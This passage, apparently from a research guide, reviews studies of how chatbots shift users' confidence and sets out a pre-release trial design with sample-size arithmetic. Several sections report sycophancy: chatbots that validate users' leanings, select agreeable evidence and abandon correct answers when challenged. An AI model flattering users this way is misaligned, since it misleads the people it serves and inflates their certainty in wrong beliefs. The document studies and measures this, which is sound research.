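Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect an AI to agree with them and correct for it. Suppose an AI's best estimate for the red bag in the marble question is 43%, but it shifts its answer 10 points towards the user's leaning. It tells someone leaning towards red 53% and someone leaning towards blue 33%. If both expect a 10-point slant, they correct for it and arrive at 43%. If the slant grows to 20 points without their knowing, they still correct for only 10 and end at 53% and 33%. This would explain why ordinary sycophancy did little harm and extra sycophancy did more.

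One result fits this explanation. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the rest. But frequent users may differ from other people in many ways. Other evidence suggests that people are poor at detecting slant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports experiments in which people who got no feedback found an adviser that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

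A simpler explanation is that 38% of the ordinary AI's points went against the user's leaning, and some of them were new and useful. People did move closer together after conversations that contained more facts, though this is only a correlation.

### Politics and personal conflicts

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied opinions that people care about. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that in the first of three experiments, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot, one told to validate their views, or one told to question them. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their attitude and certainty before and after the conversation.

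Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme, while the ordinary chatbot didn't clearly make attitudes more extreme. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. This seems inconsistent with the idea that users correct for a chatbot's agreement.

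The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Chatbots that offered facts shifted attitudes in opposite directions depending on whether they agreed with the user, while chatbots that only validated or disagreed had no detectable effect on how extreme people's attitudes were. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Both results support Batista and Griffiths's account, in which the selection of evidence causes most of the harm.

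Opinions on gun control can't be marked right or wrong, so a four-point rise in certainty doesn't show that anyone became overconfident. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used imaginary disputes in which other people agreed that the participant was at fault, which is closer to having a right answer. According to Iyer, participants who read a response that took their side rated themselves more in the right than those who read one that didn't. This tests people who start from a wrong position, but it compares an agreeable AI with a less agreeable one, so it can't show whether they would have been better off with no AI.

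### Why users' ratings are a poor guide

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree almost regardless, and the fourth had no such instructions. They repeatedly challenged each version on factual questions with a wrong or alternative answer. After these challenges, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the one without such instructions 59.6%, the supportive one 44.7% and the most agreeable one 8.7%. On questions without any pressure, all four scored about 54%.

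Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable) and satisfaction. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. The ratings may reflect its blunter tone as much as its disagreement, because the instructions changed both.

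People's confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise didn't clearly differ among the four versions of the AI. The study had no group that didn't chat, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from talking to an AI. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, though the evidence for a difference across all four versions is borderline. Since the questions had no right answers, those falls could reflect either healthy or needless doubt.

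Users don't always rate a more agreeable AI higher. Naveed and Fain's users rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's users found the extra-agreeable AI slightly less useful. But in an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, 2026), most people preferred a sycophantic style because it made them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice. A developer who tunes a product by its ratings would therefore have little reason to make it less agreeable than today's models.

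### Why the experiments disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared the AI with. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with a random sample of evidence, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no help. Their results can both be right if a chatbot is worse than a random sample of evidence but better than no help.

The tasks also gave the AI different opportunities to help. In the number puzzle, the chatbot's sequences were the only new evidence, so people had nothing else to learn from when the chatbot's choice of sequences was biased. In the 30 decisions, people could see the whole problem, and the AI could do the arithmetic or raise a point they had missed.

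The strength of the sycophancy matters too. Ordinary chatbots didn't polarize people in the decision tasks or make attitudes on gun control clearly more extreme. Chatbots that researchers instructed to agree made people surer of their initial leanings on both the tasks and gun control. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the results might be worse on subjects tied to people's identity, which their tasks mostly avoided.

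### Starting from a wrong belief and from a right one

Before recruiting participants, a developer can test the product's responses by asking the same question with opposite leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 102 other models such pairs of messages on all 30 tasks, and every model gave more support than opposition on average. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 personal disputes, each told from both sides. The ordinary version of their model found both tellers blameless in 25% of disputes, and the most agreeable version did so in 63%.

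The test with people needs questions with known answers, and some users who start out right and others who start out wrong. People who start out wrong probably know less, so it is better to assign the starting belief at random. For the French rule, the developer could show half of the learners *la plage* and *la page* and the other half *le fromage* and *le voyage*. Each learner says whether most nouns ending in *-age* are masculine or feminine, and how likely their answer is to be right. The developer keeps the learners who formed the intended belief, has them tell the AI what they think, and lets them chat with it. A comparison group spends the same time without the AI. Everyone then rates the same belief again before learning the correct rule.

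These are invented results for four groups:

| | Confidence in a right starting belief | Confidence in a wrong starting belief |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% → 65% | 60% → 65% |
| Informative AI | 60% → 85% | 60% → 25% |
| Agreeable AI | 60% → 80% | 60% → 80% |
| Informative but slanted AI | 60% → 90% | 60% → 70% |

The informative AI moves confidence in opposite directions for people who started out right and people who started out wrong, while the agreeable AI raises it in both groups. A developer who tested only people who started out right would rate the agreeable AI best, but among people who started out wrong, it leaves confidence 5 points higher than no AI does.

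The second question has to be about the starting belief, because people may change their minds. If it were about "your answer", a learner who went from 60% sure of the wrong rule to 75% sure of the correct one would show the same rise as a learner who became 75% sure of the wrong rule.

The developer should also report results separately for learners who start with the right rule and those who start with the wrong one, because users often start out right. SycEval, which is described by Iyer and by Batista and Griffiths, tested models on mathematics and medicine. The models gave way to the user in 58.2% of cases but abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. If 80% of learners started with the right rule, the agreeable AI in the table would leave every learner 80% confident, and 80% of them would be right. Calibration would be perfect on average, even though the learners with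 the wrong rule would be as confident as the others.

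## Checking for underconfidence and for confidence that is earned

A rise in confidence does no harm if accuracy rises by as much, and some people come away from an AI less sure of their answers than they should be. A developer who looks only for overconfidence will therefore misjudge some products. These invented results are for people who answer the same questions alone or with one of four products:

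| | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Product A | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Product B | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| Product C | 80% | 82% | +2 points |
| Product D | 80% | 65% | −15 points |

Product A makes people more confident but no more accurate. Product B raises confidence and accuracy equally, so its users are no more overconfident than people working alone. Product C raises accuracy more than confidence, which closes most of the gap between them. Product D makes people more accurate but less confident, which leaves them underconfident.

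If the developer checked only whether confidence rose, products A, B and C would fail and D would pass. Choosing the product with the lowest overconfidence would also favor D, but C is the best calibrated because its overconfidence is closest to zero. A fall in confidence can also be justified, as it may have been for the readers who learned less from a chatbot than from a web search and reported learning less.

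### More help, less confidence

In an experiment reported in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026), participants made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of AI support for memory and judgment. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among those who worked without support. Handing judgment to the AI led to overconfidence, while handing over both memory and judgment led to underconfidence.

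Extra help from an AI may make people less sure of a conclusion because they contribute less to it. For example, a trainee doctor who keeps a patient's symptoms in mind while an AI suggests the diagnosis has done some of the work and may feel that the conclusion is partly their own. If the AI also keeps track of the symptoms, the trainee has contributed very little and may doubt a diagnosis that they couldn't defend to a colleague.

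People may also interpret the confidence question differently when they have had a lot of help. If they rate only their own contribution, they will look underconfident about an answer the AI got right, even though they judged themselves accurately. The Middlebury undergraduates who underrated their test scores may have done something similar by leaving out lucky guesses. A developer can avoid this by asking, "How likely is it that the diagnosis you submitted is correct, whoever came up with it?"

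Whatever the cause, the experiment is a good reason to retest a product after adding a feature. If an AI that advises users also starts storing their notes, their overconfidence could turn into underconfidence.

### When confidence and accuracy rise together

In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, compared chatbots with search engines. In the main trial, 1,147 UK residents rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of these topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and rated the statements again.

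Agreement with true statements rose and agreement with false ones fell by similar amounts among people who did their research with chatbots and people who used search engines. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the search engine users. In another trial with 1,711 people, versions of GPT-4o that the researchers told to flatter or persuade users did no worse than the ordinary version.

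The false statements made this a useful test, because a chatbot that merely made people surer of everything would have raised agreement with them too. But the changes were small, less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Agreement also isn't a probability, so the trial can't show whether anyone was well calibrated.

The claim that chatbots and search are equivalent is also a little too strong. The researchers decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.13. Because this range covered the whole negligible zone, they took it as support for equivalence, but the range would have to fit inside the zone to show that. Research itself had an effect of 0.26 on the same measure, so the trial rules out a large disadvantage for chatbots but not a small one.

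Confidence and accuracy can also rise together while people remain badly overconfident. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 57 novices, who worked with either several chatbots or only the internet. People with chatbots reported more confidence throughout. Both groups were overconfident, but above 40% stated confidence, people with chatbots consistently scored higher than equally confident people without them. People who said they were 100% sure scored about 0.45 on average with chatbots and 0.35 without.

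Zhang and colleagues conclude that the chatbots improved calibration. This is true at each of the higher levels of confidence, but average overconfidence could still have increased, because people with chatbots may have used those levels more often. Suppose that everyone rates their confidence as either 40% or 100%, and that both groups get 20% right when they are 40% sure. Suppose also that, when fully sure, people without chatbots get 35% right and people with chatbots get 45% right. If people without chatbots are fully sure of 10 answers in 100 and people with chatbots are fully sure of 50, average overconfidence is 24.5 points without chatbots and 37.5 points with them. A developer should report average overconfidence as well as the calibration curve.

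### Confidence before and after taking advice

Most of these experiments measure confidence only once, after people have had help. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured it before and after. Participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. For each event, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in their own planning and in the AI's information, wrote a plan, and rated both again. The AI's advice was a fixed reply from GPT-4.

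In the first study, 200 people could ask for the advice, and did so for 81% of the events. They were more likely to ask if they had little confidence in themselves or a lot in the AI. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to get advice on the second and third events or to plan all four alone. The advice made plans more complete. GPT-4 checked each plan against a model answer, and people with advice included 55.5% of the steps in that answer, compared with 43.5% for people without.

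Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI. The rise in confidence in the AI is clear, but their analysis supports a narrower conclusion about self-confidence. Compared with having no advice, having it raised the self-confidence of people who began less sure, lowered that of people who began surer, and made no difference for people who began with average confidence. If the average person's plans improved but their self-confidence didn't rise, the advice may have made some people less overconfident and others underconfident, but ratings from 1 to 7 can't show which.

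The extra confidence also didn't carry over to later work. Before the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, people who had received advice were no more confident in themselves than people who hadn't. This differs from the 2015 search experiments, in which looking things up made people feel more knowledgeable about unrelated topics.

The two studies had different results on whether confidence matched the quality of the plans. In the first, among people who took the advice, the more self-confident wrote slightly less complete plans, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the AI had disrupted their calibration. But confident people also copied less of the advice, which was very detailed, so they would have scored lower on completeness anyway. In the second study, which randomly assigned who got the advice, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and the advice didn't clearly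 change this. The second result is the better guide to the AI's effect.

### Who gains from AI help

People who judge themselves well should be better at deciding when to take advice. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this by asking 732 Americans to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. They showed 493 randomly chosen participants an AI's estimates for half of the photographs. The AI was well calibrated and more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Participants knew that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

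Caplin and colleagues measured each person's accuracy and calibration on the photographs shown without AI estimates. They defined calibration as the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, so overconfidence and underconfidence counted equally. About 80% of people working alone were overconfident.

The AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people who were equally accurate without the AI, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. People who were poor at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

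Less confident people did relatively worse on photographs the AI got wrong, which suggests they deferred to it when they shouldn't have, while more confident people did relatively worse on photographs it got right. 68% of people with the AI would have scored higher by copying it every time, so with an AI this good, ignoring its advice was the more common problem. Deferring needlessly would do more harm with a weaker AI, or with users who know more than the AI does.

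Caplin and colleagues also estimated how the AI affected inequality by comparing the predicted accuracy of people at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The gap was 5.84 points without AI and 3.86 with it. In a simulation where everybody was perfectly calibrated, it shrank to 2.30.

That simulation assumes that improving people's calibration would make them better at using the AI. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI but not calibration, and well-calibrated people may differ in other ways. But calibration was almost unrelated to scores among people who never saw the AI, so it probably isn't just another measure of ability. The result also held when the researchers accounted for scores on a short intelligence test.

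### What underconfidence costs

Underconfident people may give up right answers. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 endoscopists (doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera) to look for early cancer and precancerous changes in 96 videos of patients with Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. For half of the videos, the doctors first gave a diagnosis on their own, then gave another with an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows what happened to 1,034 diagnoses.

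| First diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept 629 of 640 (98%) | Kept 50 of 70 (71%) |
| Wrong | Corrected 86 of 240 (36%) | Corrected 5 of 84 (6%) |

Using the AI, doctors corrected 91 wrong diagnoses and dropped 31 right ones, raising their accuracy from about 69% to 74%. But when the AI was wrong, they dropped 29% of their right diagnoses. On a scale from 0 to 9, their initial confidence averaged 2.80 in the right diagnoses they dropped and 3.44 in the wrong ones they corrected, so their confidence didn't help them tell which diagnoses to keep.

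For the other half of the videos, doctors used the AI first and then judged the same videos without it. Their confidence fell, but their accuracy didn't. They may have become underconfident, or they may have been overconfident with the AI and dropped to the right level without it. They may also have remembered what the AI had highlighted, which would have kept their accuracy up. Using new videos for the second round would have shown how well they could do alone.

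People who doubt themselves may also defer to an AI and stop using what they know. Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed important steps from the AI's advice. In their second study, people who received this advice included 17.9% of the missing steps in their plans, compared with 24.7% for people who planned alone. So some people left out steps they would have thought of on their own. Because the advice was randomly assigned, the gap came from deferring to the AI rather than from weaker planners asking for help.

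Underconfidence may also make people stop trying. Liu gave people 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more that everyone had to do alone. Those who had used the AI skipped 20% of the last three and solved 57%, while the others skipped 11% and solved 74%. However, the experiment excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which favored the group without AI because the AI could help weak participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, which used a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude, the gaps were smaller. The AI group skipped 10% and solved 71%, while the others skipped 7% and solved 77%. The difference in skipping could be chance.

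In the second experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who had mostly asked for hints. Because people chose how to use the AI, other differences between the groups could explain this gap, although the two groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so caution doesn't explain why they skipped problems. They may have been bored or annoyed at losing the AI, and Liu didn't measure confidence. A developer can test for underconfidence by asking people, before each problem, how likely they are to solve it. If people who used the AI give lower estimates than equally able people who didn't, and skip the problems they rate lowest, they have probably lost confidence. If their estimates are just as high, they more likely skipped problems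 out of boredom or annoyance.

### Telling underconfidence from caution

A pharmacist who is 95% sure of a dose may still look it up, because a mistake could be fatal. Underconfidence means underestimating your chance of being right. If the pharmacist is right 95% of the time when 95% sure, their estimate is accurate, and they are being cautious because they want a higher chance before acting. To tell caution from underconfidence, a developer needs to know how sure people are, what they do, and whether they would have been right.

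To tell whether people were right to say "I don't know," researchers therefore need to ask for their best guesses afterwards. Suppose that people gain 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one, as in the film studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, and say "I don't know" to 40 of 100 questions. If 12 of their 40 guesses are right, they were wise to hold back, because answering would have cost them $1.60. If 28 are right, they missed out on $1.60 and probably underestimated what they knew. The guesses should come at the end of the session, since people who expect to have to guess anyway may stop saying "I don't know."

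The developer also needs a rule for what counts as withholding an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I'm not sure", but treated a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer. Two people applying this rule agreed on nearly every response, but the two language models the researchers tried applied it unreliably.

The usual way to study changed answers is to have people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, used this method in an experiment on predicting people's incomes and found that participants made more errors when their confidence didn't match whether they were right. The researchers call a person underconfident about an answer if it is right but the person's confidence in it is low. This makes answers easy to sort, but it can mislabel well-calibrated people. Someone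 who guesses on a true-or-false test and reports 50% confidence will be right half the time, and each of those right answers would count as underconfident if 50% counts as low.

Dropping a right answer doesn't prove underconfidence either, because sensible deference will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose that Emil and Farah each answer 100 true-or-false questions, and both think they are right 60% of the time. Emil is, but Farah is right 80% of the time. Both know that the AI is right 70% of the time, so they switch to its answer whenever it disagrees with theirs. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, these are the results:

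| | Emil | Farah |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before seeing the AI | 60 | 80 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 24 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 28 | 14 |
| Right answers after seeing the AI | 70 | 70 |

Emil gives up 18 right answers but gains 10 overall, so it made sense for him to defer. Farah loses 10 overall because she underestimates herself. They give up a similar number of right answers, so the developer can tell them apart only by also counting the wrong answers they corrected and comparing their first answers with their stated confidence. The AI in this comparison needs to make errors at the product's real rate, because an AI with many planted errors would make Emil look underconfident too.

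Asking people to answer before they see the AI's response may itself lower their confidence, as it did in Flanagin and Lew's trivia experiment. A developer could therefore ask only half of the participants to answer first, use their changed answers to study deference, and use the other half to measure the product's ordinary effect on confidence.

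## Designing the trial to run before release

One trial can cover most of what a developer needs to learn about readers, students, wrong answers and underconfidence if participants use the product on realistic material, rate their confidence in each of their answers and come back a week later. Running a separate experiment on each would take months for every release.

### A protocol for a summarizer and one for a tutor

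Both protocols have three groups of participants, or *arms*. One works without AI, one uses the current product, and one uses the release candidate, the version the developer intends to release. The arm without AI shows whether the product harms people's judgment at all, and the arm with the current product shows whether the new version changes anything.

| | Summarizer | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Original documents; current summaries; new summaries | Textbook and notes; current tutor; new tutor |
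| Material | Six documents of kinds that users often summarize | Practice problems on a topic that students often bring to the tutor |
| Before the session | Short quiz on the subjects | Short test on the topic |
| Planted error | A false claim in one summary | A wrong explanation of one problem |
| Confidence | A probability for each answer | A predicted score for next week's test, then a probability for each answer |
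| Test the same day, without help | Four questions per document | 20 new problems |
| Test a week later, without help | New questions on the same documents | 20 more new problems |
| Main outcome | Overconfidence on the same-day test | Predicted minus actual score on next week's test |

The documents and topics should be a random sample of what people use the product for, taken with their permission, or public material that resembles it. The developer shouldn't reuse documents from earlier tuning, because the new version will look better on them than it is. Drawing each participant's documents from a large pool, such as six from a pool of 60, makes the result less likely to depend on the oddities of a few texts.

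In the summarizer trial, five of the six summaries are exactly as the product wrote them, including any mistakes. The 20 questions on these five form the main score, so the developer doesn't have to weight the results by the product's error rate. The researcher inserts a false claim into the remaining summary, which comes fourth, fifth or sixth at random. Some participants see a given summary with the false claim and others see the original, so the developer can compare their answers to the same questions.

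After the trial, the developer has to tell participants which claim was false. If the claim was about health or money, the developer should tell them right after the first test and leave that document out of the second test. Students using an AI tutor should always get the correction before they go home.

Somebody who rejects everything an AI produces will catch all of its errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that researchers must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Cohen and colleagues likewise recommend scoring responses to right and wrong AI answers separately. In the tutor trial, this means counting how many students notice the wrong explanation and how many reject a right one.

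The software should also record what people do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking which sources people open, because people who rely heavily on an AI and seldom check it may be relying on it too much even when the usual measures show no problem. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted misinformation in an AI's replies and observed how people worked. The people misled least tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently after checking the AI's reply, while those misled most kept going back to the replies.

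### Fixing the plan in advance

With this many measurements, a developer could easily find one that makes the product look good. If ten unrelated measures each have a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't there, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Researchers also have limited consensus on how to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on human–AI decisions.

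The remedy is *preregistration*, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan should name the main outcome, the reasons for excluding participants, the cutoff between beginners and more knowledgeable people, and the result that would stop the release. The report should label all other analyses as exploratory.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for stating the result, which includes the population and task, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. A developer might write: "Among British adults reading summaries of news articles, the new version raised overconfidence on a same-day test by 1 point compared with the current version (95% confidence interval −2.5 to +4.5)." Readers can then see that the trial didn't cover medical summaries or what people believe a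 month later.

### Who takes part, and when

Participants should resemble the product's users in what they know and how they talk. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most studies of how much AI helps people will use college students, who are probably motivated and already familiar with AI. Results from such a sample would be a poor guide to how a summarizer affects hospital patients.

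Results can also depend on participants' dialect. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people completed online shopping tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with an AI customer-service agent. The tasks succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A trial that included only the first group would have missed this difference.

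Familiarity with AI can also change the result. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of AI help. One, from an AI company, said that a complete novice might gain little from a tool at first but do much better after six months of learning to use it. The developer can ask people how often they use AI, then randomize frequent and infrequent users separately so that every arm has a similar mix.

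A developer should run the cheap stages often, and can compare summaries with their sources for every new version. The expensive stages should wait until the product's wording and layout have settled. A pilot with 30 to 50 people will then show whether the questions are clear and how much overconfidence varies from person to person.

The full trial comes last and tests the exact version the developer plans to release, early enough that a bad result can still delay the launch. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* warns that ethical review, the experiment and its interpretation could take weeks to months. An online trial of a summarizer might fit into one month, but a tutor trial in schools has to follow the school calendar.

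One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway. If chance or logistics decides who gets the new version first, the developer needs to add only a short quiz to compare early users with those still waiting.

### How many people

A trial can show that a new version is at most a little worse than the version it is compared with, but not that the two are equally good, because chance will always produce some difference between them. Before the trial, the developer sets the largest worsening it will accept, called the *non-inferiority margin*. Suppose the margin is 5 points of overconfidence. After the trial, the developer calculates how much more overconfident the new version's users were than the comparison arm, with a 95% confidence interval around the difference. The new version passes only if the whole interval is below +5.

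The number of people needed in each arm is:

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / M²

σ is the standard deviation of overconfidence from person to person, and M is the margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a version that is worse by exactly the margin to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of passing a version that is no worse at all, which is called the trial's *power*. If σ is 0.20 and the margin is 0.05, then n = 2 × 0.04 × 7.85 / 0.0025, or about 252.

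| Margin | People per arm | Total for three arms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | 189 |
| 5 points | 252 | 756 |
| 3 points | 698 | 2,094 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 4,710 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people the trial needs. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants. A trial that split 110 people into two arms could reliably rule out only a worsening of about 11 points or more.

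The formula assumes that the new version is no worse than the comparison. If it is actually 1 point worse, which the developer would accept, it will pass a trial with 252 people per arm only 61% of the time, and restoring the 80% chance would take 393 per arm. If, by bad luck, the new version's users turned out 2 points more overconfident in the trial, the interval would run from −1.5 to +5.5 and the version would fail, although the trial hadn't shown that it was worse. The developer would then have to run a new trial, because adding people to the first one until the version passes would defeat the purpose of fixing the plan in advance.

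The standard deviation of 0.20 is also an assumption, and a pilot should replace it with a measured value. With 20 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, luck on the test alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.10, and real differences between people make up the rest. Doubling the test to 40 questions would reduce the number of people needed from 252 to about 219, while halving it to 10 would raise the number to about 318. Beyond 20 questions or so, adding people is usually a better use of resources than lengthening the test.

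The trial needs fewer people if it measures each person's overconfidence in the opening quiz and adjusts for it. If overconfidence in the quiz has a correlation of 0.5 with overconfidence in the main test, the number of people needed falls by a quarter, to 189.

Other features of the trial push the number up:

- If a fifth of participants don't return after a week, the developer has to start with 315 per arm.
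- If the new version has to pass against both the current product and no AI, 337 per arm will give each comparison 90% power, and so at least an 80% chance of passing both.
- To rule out a 5-point worsening among beginners alone, the trial needs 252 beginners in each arm.
- If classmates are likely to share tips or answers, the developer should randomize whole classes. Students in the same class resemble each other, so each adds less information. With classes of 25 and a typical similarity (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the trial needs 3.4 times as many students, or about 35 classes per arm.

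*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* chose its sample size by simulating the experiment with pilot data. A developer can account for dropouts and uneven groups the same way, by simulating a thousand trials that include them and counting how many reach the right conclusion.

A company needs stronger evidence to advertise that its tutor improves people's calibration than to decide whether to release an update. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. It cites research in the social and behavioral sciences in which only about half of published claims held up with new data, and the effects were typically less than half their original size.

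### Choosing the margin

A 5-point margin is a convenient choice, but a developer has to explain why it is acceptable, for example by converting it into mistakes. Suppose readers give 1,000 answers, half of them with 90% confidence. If they are well calibrated, 50 of those 500 confident answers are wrong. If average overconfidence across all the answers rises by 5 points, entirely because the confident answers become less accurate, 100 are wrong. A 5-point margin could therefore allow the release of a product that doubles the number of confident mistakes. That may be tolerable for summaries of film reviews, but a summarizer of drug leaflets needs a smaller margin.

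Earlier experiments also help show whether a margin is too generous or too strict. In Shaw and Nave's reasoning problems, an assistant that was wrong about half the time made people about 6 points more overconfident than those who worked alone. That assistant could have passed a trial with a 10-point margin. But Klopukh's students became about 6 points more overconfident just from reading their passages twice, so with a margin of 1 or 2 points, an AI would have to meet a standard that ordinary studying does not.

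It can be reasonable for a developer to tolerate more overconfidence from a product that makes people much more accurate, but the plan should state this trade-off in advance. For example, it could specify that the margin rises to 7 points if accuracy rises by at least 10.

If each new version can pass by keeping users' overconfidence within 5 points of the previous version's, five releases in a row could each add 4 points, all pass, and leave users 20 points more overconfident. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this *biocreep*. Comparing every release with people who have no AI, using the same margin each time, prevents it.

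The test detects only a rise in overconfidence, so a product that left its users 15 points underconfident would pass. The developer can add a lower limit, for example by requiring that average overconfidence not fall below −5 points.

### How a trial can mislead

*Asking about confidence can change how people perform.* Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, had 121 people solve 12 visual puzzles. After each puzzle, some rated how confident they were that their answer was correct, some rated how likely it was to be correct, and a control group compared the colors of two squares. Average scores were about the same. But among people who had expected to do badly, those who rated their confidence did worse than the control group, while those who rated how likely they were to be right did not.

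In an earlier experiment with 102 people, confident people did better when the rating included the word "confident", even when the rating was about the colored squares. Double and Birney conclude that the word reminds people how capable they feel. Each group had about 40 people or fewer, and the direct comparison between "confident" and "likely" was inconclusive. Still, a developer could ask "How likely is it that your answer is right?", which is just as plain.

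Asking people to rate likelihood instead of confidence may make the measurement less accurate. Ratings of confidence separated people's right answers from their wrong ones better than ratings of likelihood did, with gammas of 0.68 and 0.44. Double and Birney's explanation is that the word "confident" strengthens the influence of confidence on performance. If so, the 0.68 is partly a result of the question's wording. The developer should use the same wording in every trial, because otherwise a change in wording could be mistaken for a change in the product.

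The effect of asking for confidence ratings probably depends on the task. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* reports that the ratings affect accuracy less, and less reliably, in simple perceptual tasks than in complex reasoning. Double and Birney's review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019), covers evidence that judgments of learning, which are predictions, also change performance. To detect these effects, the developer can add to each arm a small group that takes the same test without giving ratings. If that group scores differently or says "I don't know" more often, as people did in the film studies that didn't ask for ratings, asking for ratings has changed the behavior the trial is supposed to measure.

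*The comparison group may not be comparable.* A developer should be suspicious of any comparison group recruited in a different month, on a different website or at a different rate of pay, like the one in Fernandes and colleagues' first ChatGPT study. Unequal losses can also make the groups differ, for example if a tenth of one arm drops out or fails the checks and hardly anybody in the other arm does.

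The control group may also be using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, notes that participants in these trials, unlike patients in a drug trial, can get the treatment outside the laboratory, and that search engines increasingly have AI built in. In the tutor trial, students with the textbook have a week to ask a chatbot about the topic. Paskov and colleagues' experts suggest lending people restricted laptops, blocking websites, and letting participants admit at the end that they used AI without losing their payment. The developer should report the results both with and without those who admit it.

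*The trial's questions may be ones that the AI gets wrong.* Researchers sometimes choose such questions on purpose, as Marcoccia and colleagues did with their film details, but in a release trial they would exaggerate the harm. An AI error rate much higher in the trial than in a random sample of real use is a sign of this problem, so the report should give both rates.

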